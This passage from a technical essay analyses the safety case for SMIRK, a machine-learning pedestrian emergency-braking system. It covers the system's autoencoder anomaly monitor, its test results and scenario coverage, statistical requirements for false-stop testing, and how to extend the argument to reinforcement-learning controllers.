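The autoencoder tries to reconstruct the part of the image that contains the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues chose this threshold so that the number of rejected validation images would roughly equal the number that showed something other than a pedestrian. The only non-pedestrian objects in the development data were cylinders. If cylinders were as common in the validation images as in the rest of the development data, the threshold depends on only about 64 images of cylinders.

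The autoencoder first received the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the reconstruction error hardly differed between a pedestrian and a simple shape. Giving it only the detected object fixed that, but the monitor no longer covers most of the scene. It also receives no input when the detector misses a pedestrian, so it can reduce false braking but not missed braking. If the braking system needs protection from fog, it would require a second monitor that checks the whole image.

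The autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 m away. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it permanently treats that object as an anomaly. Otherwise, SMIRK could reject a cylinder at 30 m and then brake for it at 9 m.

### What the monitor cost

Borg and colleagues used different pedestrians and shapes for each stage. They developed SMIRK with three adults and a cylinder and tested it internally with two other adults, a sphere and a cone. For the final verification, a separate team used a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid. The table counts errors within 80 m.

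| | False detections, detector alone | False detections, with autoencoder | Missed pedestrians, detector alone | Missed pedestrians, with autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections in both tests, and adding the autoencoder brought false detections well below it. In the internal test, the autoencoder removed only 20 correct detections. In the verification, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, all within 50 m of the car. That is about nine correct detections removed for every false one.

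Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK misses 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 m, well under the limit of 7%. But its autoencoder rejected 2,546 correct detections of the road worker, compared with 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. If the three appeared equally often within 50 m, which the scripted scenarios make likely, SMIRK misses the road worker in about 8% of images at these distances. The detector had recognized the road worker almost every time, so the autoencoder caused nearly all of these misses. Unusual clothing may be the reason, as in the IIHS tests with reflective strips. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately only for the child, whom they considered the hardest case.

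The autoencoder monitor also causes SMIRK to fail the original requirement that at most 1% of five-image sequences contain two or more misses. With the detector alone, 0.13% of sequences did, but adding the monitor raised the share to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their results table gives the limit as 3%. They don't explain why the two limits differ.

### The 38 scenarios

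To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. The scenarios cover every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, but not every larger combination. The team then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in distances, speeds and other values.

SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape, and it avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios. In all 25, it sent the brake command as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds. The slowest image took 51.6 ms to process, within the 100 ms limit.

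In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 m ahead runs toward a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hits the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian starts 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the impact speed is 3.11 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² from the start would have cut the impact speed in the first case to about 3.4 m/s and avoided the second collision. Something, perhaps the radar or the simulated brakes, therefore delayed or weakened the braking. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is only that braking begins. A safety case for a brake should also set a maximum impact speed.

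There was no false braking in 26 runs. If the runs were a random sample, this would show only that false braking occurs in fewer than 11% of runs, with 95% confidence. They weren't random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### What simple shapes can prove

The tests with shapes are useful evidence that the autoencoder can reject objects that look nothing like a person. But SMIRK's hazard analysis is about mistaking other things for pedestrians, and on a real road these would include animals, statues, posters and tree trunks. A threshold that separates a cube from a person could easily accept a statue. Hodge and colleagues call the difference in performance between very unfamiliar inputs and those close to the training data an open problem.

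The simulator also makes the problem artificial. Its scenes contain only what a programmer puts there, so the detector's training images show almost nothing but pedestrians, road and fields. Borg and colleagues found that the detector couldn't learn to distinguish people from shapes until they added pictures of cylinders. Training images from real streets would have included thousands of bins, signs and bollards. The radar is also unrealistic. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every shape has the signature of a simple sphere.

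A real car should brake for a large solid cube in its lane. SMIRK can ignore the cube only because Borg and colleagues assume that the car has other systems for other obstacles. The safety case for the whole car would have to show that it has them.

Permanent rejection is the riskiest part of the design because SMIRK ignores a wrongly rejected pedestrian until the car has passed or hit them. If it checked again in the next image, the error would delay it by only a tenth of a second, or 2 m at 70 km/h. Borg and colleagues don't say whether their image counts account for this rule. If they don't, the effect on the road worker could be much larger than 8%. Over 20 images, an error rate of 8% per image would make SMIRK permanently reject the worker in about 8% of approaches if the errors all occur in the same approaches, but in about 80% if they are spread at random. SMIRK braked for the worker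 in all eight system runs, but eight runs can't rule out a failure rate of 30%.

A safer rule would reject an object only after several images support doing so, and would allow later images to reverse the decision. In a busier operational design domain, the car would also have to track each object. If the tracker confused a traffic cone with the person next to it, the system could apply the cone's rejection to the person.

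### The argument for a monitor

SMIRK's autoencoder serves only to prevent false braking. A monitor that protects a learned brake against unfamiliar inputs in general needs a broader safety argument. The main claim could be that such inputs rarely cause missed or false braking in the operational design domain. Six smaller claims would have to support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The developers have identified the shifts that matter. | An analysis of the operational design domain; recorded drives; for each shift, the component that handles it |
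| The monitor detects harmful shifts in time. | Closed-loop tests, including the slowest alarms; worst-case response time on the car's computer |
| False alarms are tolerable. | Hours of normal driving in each kind of condition; tests of what the car does after a false alarm |
| The fallback is safe. | Its error rates during alarms; runs with the fallback alone and with traffic behind |
| The monitor rarely fails when the brake does. | The share of the brake's errors that the monitor misses; separate sensors, data or computers |
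| The argument stays valid after release. | Alarm logs and complaints; new tests after each update; limits that trigger a review |

**Identifying the shifts.** No list of shifts is complete. Hodge and colleagues describe a gap between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify, and unfamiliar inputs tend to come from that gap. Developers can estimate how much they have missed with a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. If engineers sort 500 alarms from test drives by cause and ten causes appear only once, the chance that the next alarm has a new cause is about 10/500, or 2%. This estimate covers only shifts that trigger an alarm, so engineers should also review a random sample of ordinary driving.

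Evidence that a monitor detects out-of-distribution data often doesn't show whether the vehicle is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticize research that treats "out-of-distribution" as meaning "unsafe", and they note that most studies measure how unfamiliar data affect the learned component but not the whole system. They also found that few papers report running times and even fewer report the worst-case times that a safety case requires.

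SMIRK's fallback is to do nothing and leave the braking to the driver. The safety case calls this acceptable, but its evidence consists of tests with simple shapes, for which doing nothing is correct. The tests don't measure whether drivers notice a pedestrian that the monitor has wrongly rejected.

Suppose a learned braking system fails in 1% of emergencies and its monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar inputs. If these failures are independent, both systems fail in 0.1% of emergencies. If the monitor instead misses half of the cases in which the braking system fails, both fail in 0.5%. A developer therefore has to measure the monitor's miss rate on cases in which the braking system fails.

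Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors that are part of the learned component from separate models around it. Scores based on the perception network's hidden layers belong to the first group, and their performance depends closely on that network. A separate model is more independent, but not completely. SMIRK's detector and autoencoder are separate networks, but both were trained on the same three pedestrians, and the autoencoder receives only what the detector selects.

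Roads, cars and software change after release. An alarm rate that doubles within a month may be the first sign of a new kind of headlight or a badly fitted windscreen. Hodge and colleagues say a lasting shift will probably require the developer to retrain the model and update the safety case. The monitor usually needs retraining too, because its baseline for normal inputs comes from the old data.

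### How many hours without a false stop?

The calculation used for the 108 normal runs also works for hours of driving. If false stops happen independently and at a constant rate, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below λ per hour after T hours without one, where

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

If one false stop happens during the test, the developer needs 4.74/λ hours for the same confidence. The second row of the table uses the tolerable rate estimated earlier from the Hyundai recall, and the third uses the rate of reports alone.

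| Highest acceptable rate | Hours with no false stop | Hours with one false stop | Time for 1,000 cars at two hours a day, with no false stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 474 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 3,400 hours | 10,200 | 16,100 | 5 days |
| 1 in 336,000 hours | 1,010,000 | 1,590,000 | About 500 days |

A test that allows no false stops is hard to pass. A monitor that only just meets the target passes 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance, a monitor has to be 28 times better than the target, or one false stop in about 97,000 hours for the second row. A longer test that allows some false stops is fairer. If the developer drives 57,700 hours and allows up to ten, the result gives the same confidence, but a monitor only 2.4 times better than the target has a 90% chance of passing. The developer has to choose the length and the limit on false stops before the test starts.

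The hours also have to include the right conditions. If it rains heavily 2% of the time, 10,200 hours include only 204 hours of heavy rain. With no false stops in those 204 hours, the developer can claim a rate of no more than one false stop per 68 hours of heavy rain. After an update that changes the monitor's scores, the old hours may no longer count. The simplest way to check is to replay the recorded drives through the new version, as long as the recordings contain everything the monitor uses.

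Developers should measure missed braking per emergency rather than per hour of driving, because emergencies are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a developer needs to test it on 299 emergencies, drawn at random from those it will meet, without a single miss. Nearly all of these would have to be staged or simulated, so the choice of scenarios matters more than the number.

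### If reinforcement learning controls the brake

SMIRK's braking is a fixed rule, so its safety case does not cover a controller that learned by trial and error. AMLAS would need changes to cover such a controller. Its third stage checks whether the data are complete, balanced and correctly labelled, but a reinforcement-learning controller has no labelled data. It learns from a simulator and a reward, and its actions determine which situations it experiences. The developer would have to argue that the simulated car behaves like the real one, that training included enough emergencies, and that the reward describes a good stop. The reward described at the start, for instance, does not include the car behind.

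Random tests are also weak evidence that such a controller is safe. Vardhan and Sztipanovits found a failure rate of one in 10,738 runs. At that rate, a developer who tried 1,000 random runs would have a 91% chance of seeing no failures.

Formal verification can check a whole range of starting distances and speeds at once. It calculates every state the car could reach after one time step, then repeats this for each further step. If none of these states is a collision, the controller is safe for every starting point in the range. This is practical because braking controllers can be tiny. The one from Tran and colleagues has about 1,700 parameters, while SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 7.5 million. Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered formal methods less mature for a network that complex.

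The four-second proof by Tran and colleagues covers only part of a stop. If the car starts 97 m from the obstacle at 25 m/s and slows evenly to stop 2 m short of it, after four seconds it is still moving at about 12 m/s and is 23 m from the obstacle. The simulator's full brakes could then stop the car within 6 m, so a verified fallback could complete the safety argument.

The proof also assumes an exact distance and a known response to the brakes. The developer could instead prove that the car stops safely whenever the distance estimate is off by less than, say, 1 m and the deceleration is within 10% of what the model predicts. A monitor would then raise an alarm when either error may be outside its limit. This task is more precise than detecting anything unusual, and the proof establishes how much error the brake can tolerate.

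Most monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is, not the error in the distance estimate. A familiar-looking image can produce an error of 3 m, and the proof would no longer apply, even though the monitor raised no alarm. Radar can check the distance more directly, and a transition detector can check the brakes, within the limits described earlier.

In 2025, researchers including some of AMLAS's developers proposed AMLAS-RL, a version for reinforcement learning, and demonstrated it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without collisions. There is no well-known published example of a complete safety case for a reinforcement-learning emergency brake. The main parts exist separately (a proof for a small controller, monitors for its inputs, and a worked example of the argument in SMIRK), but somebody would still have to show that they work together in the same car.
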